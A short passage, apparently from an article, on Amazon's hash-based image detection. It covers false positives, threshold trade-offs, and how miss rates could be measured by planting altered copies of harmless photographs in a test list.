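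Amazon says it has since improved its detection and substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold could reduce false positives but also miss more altered copies. To show that the new system is better, Amazon would need to measure its miss rate before and after the change. It could do this without handling illegal images by adding the hashes of harmless photographs to a test copy of the list and planting altered versions in the data.
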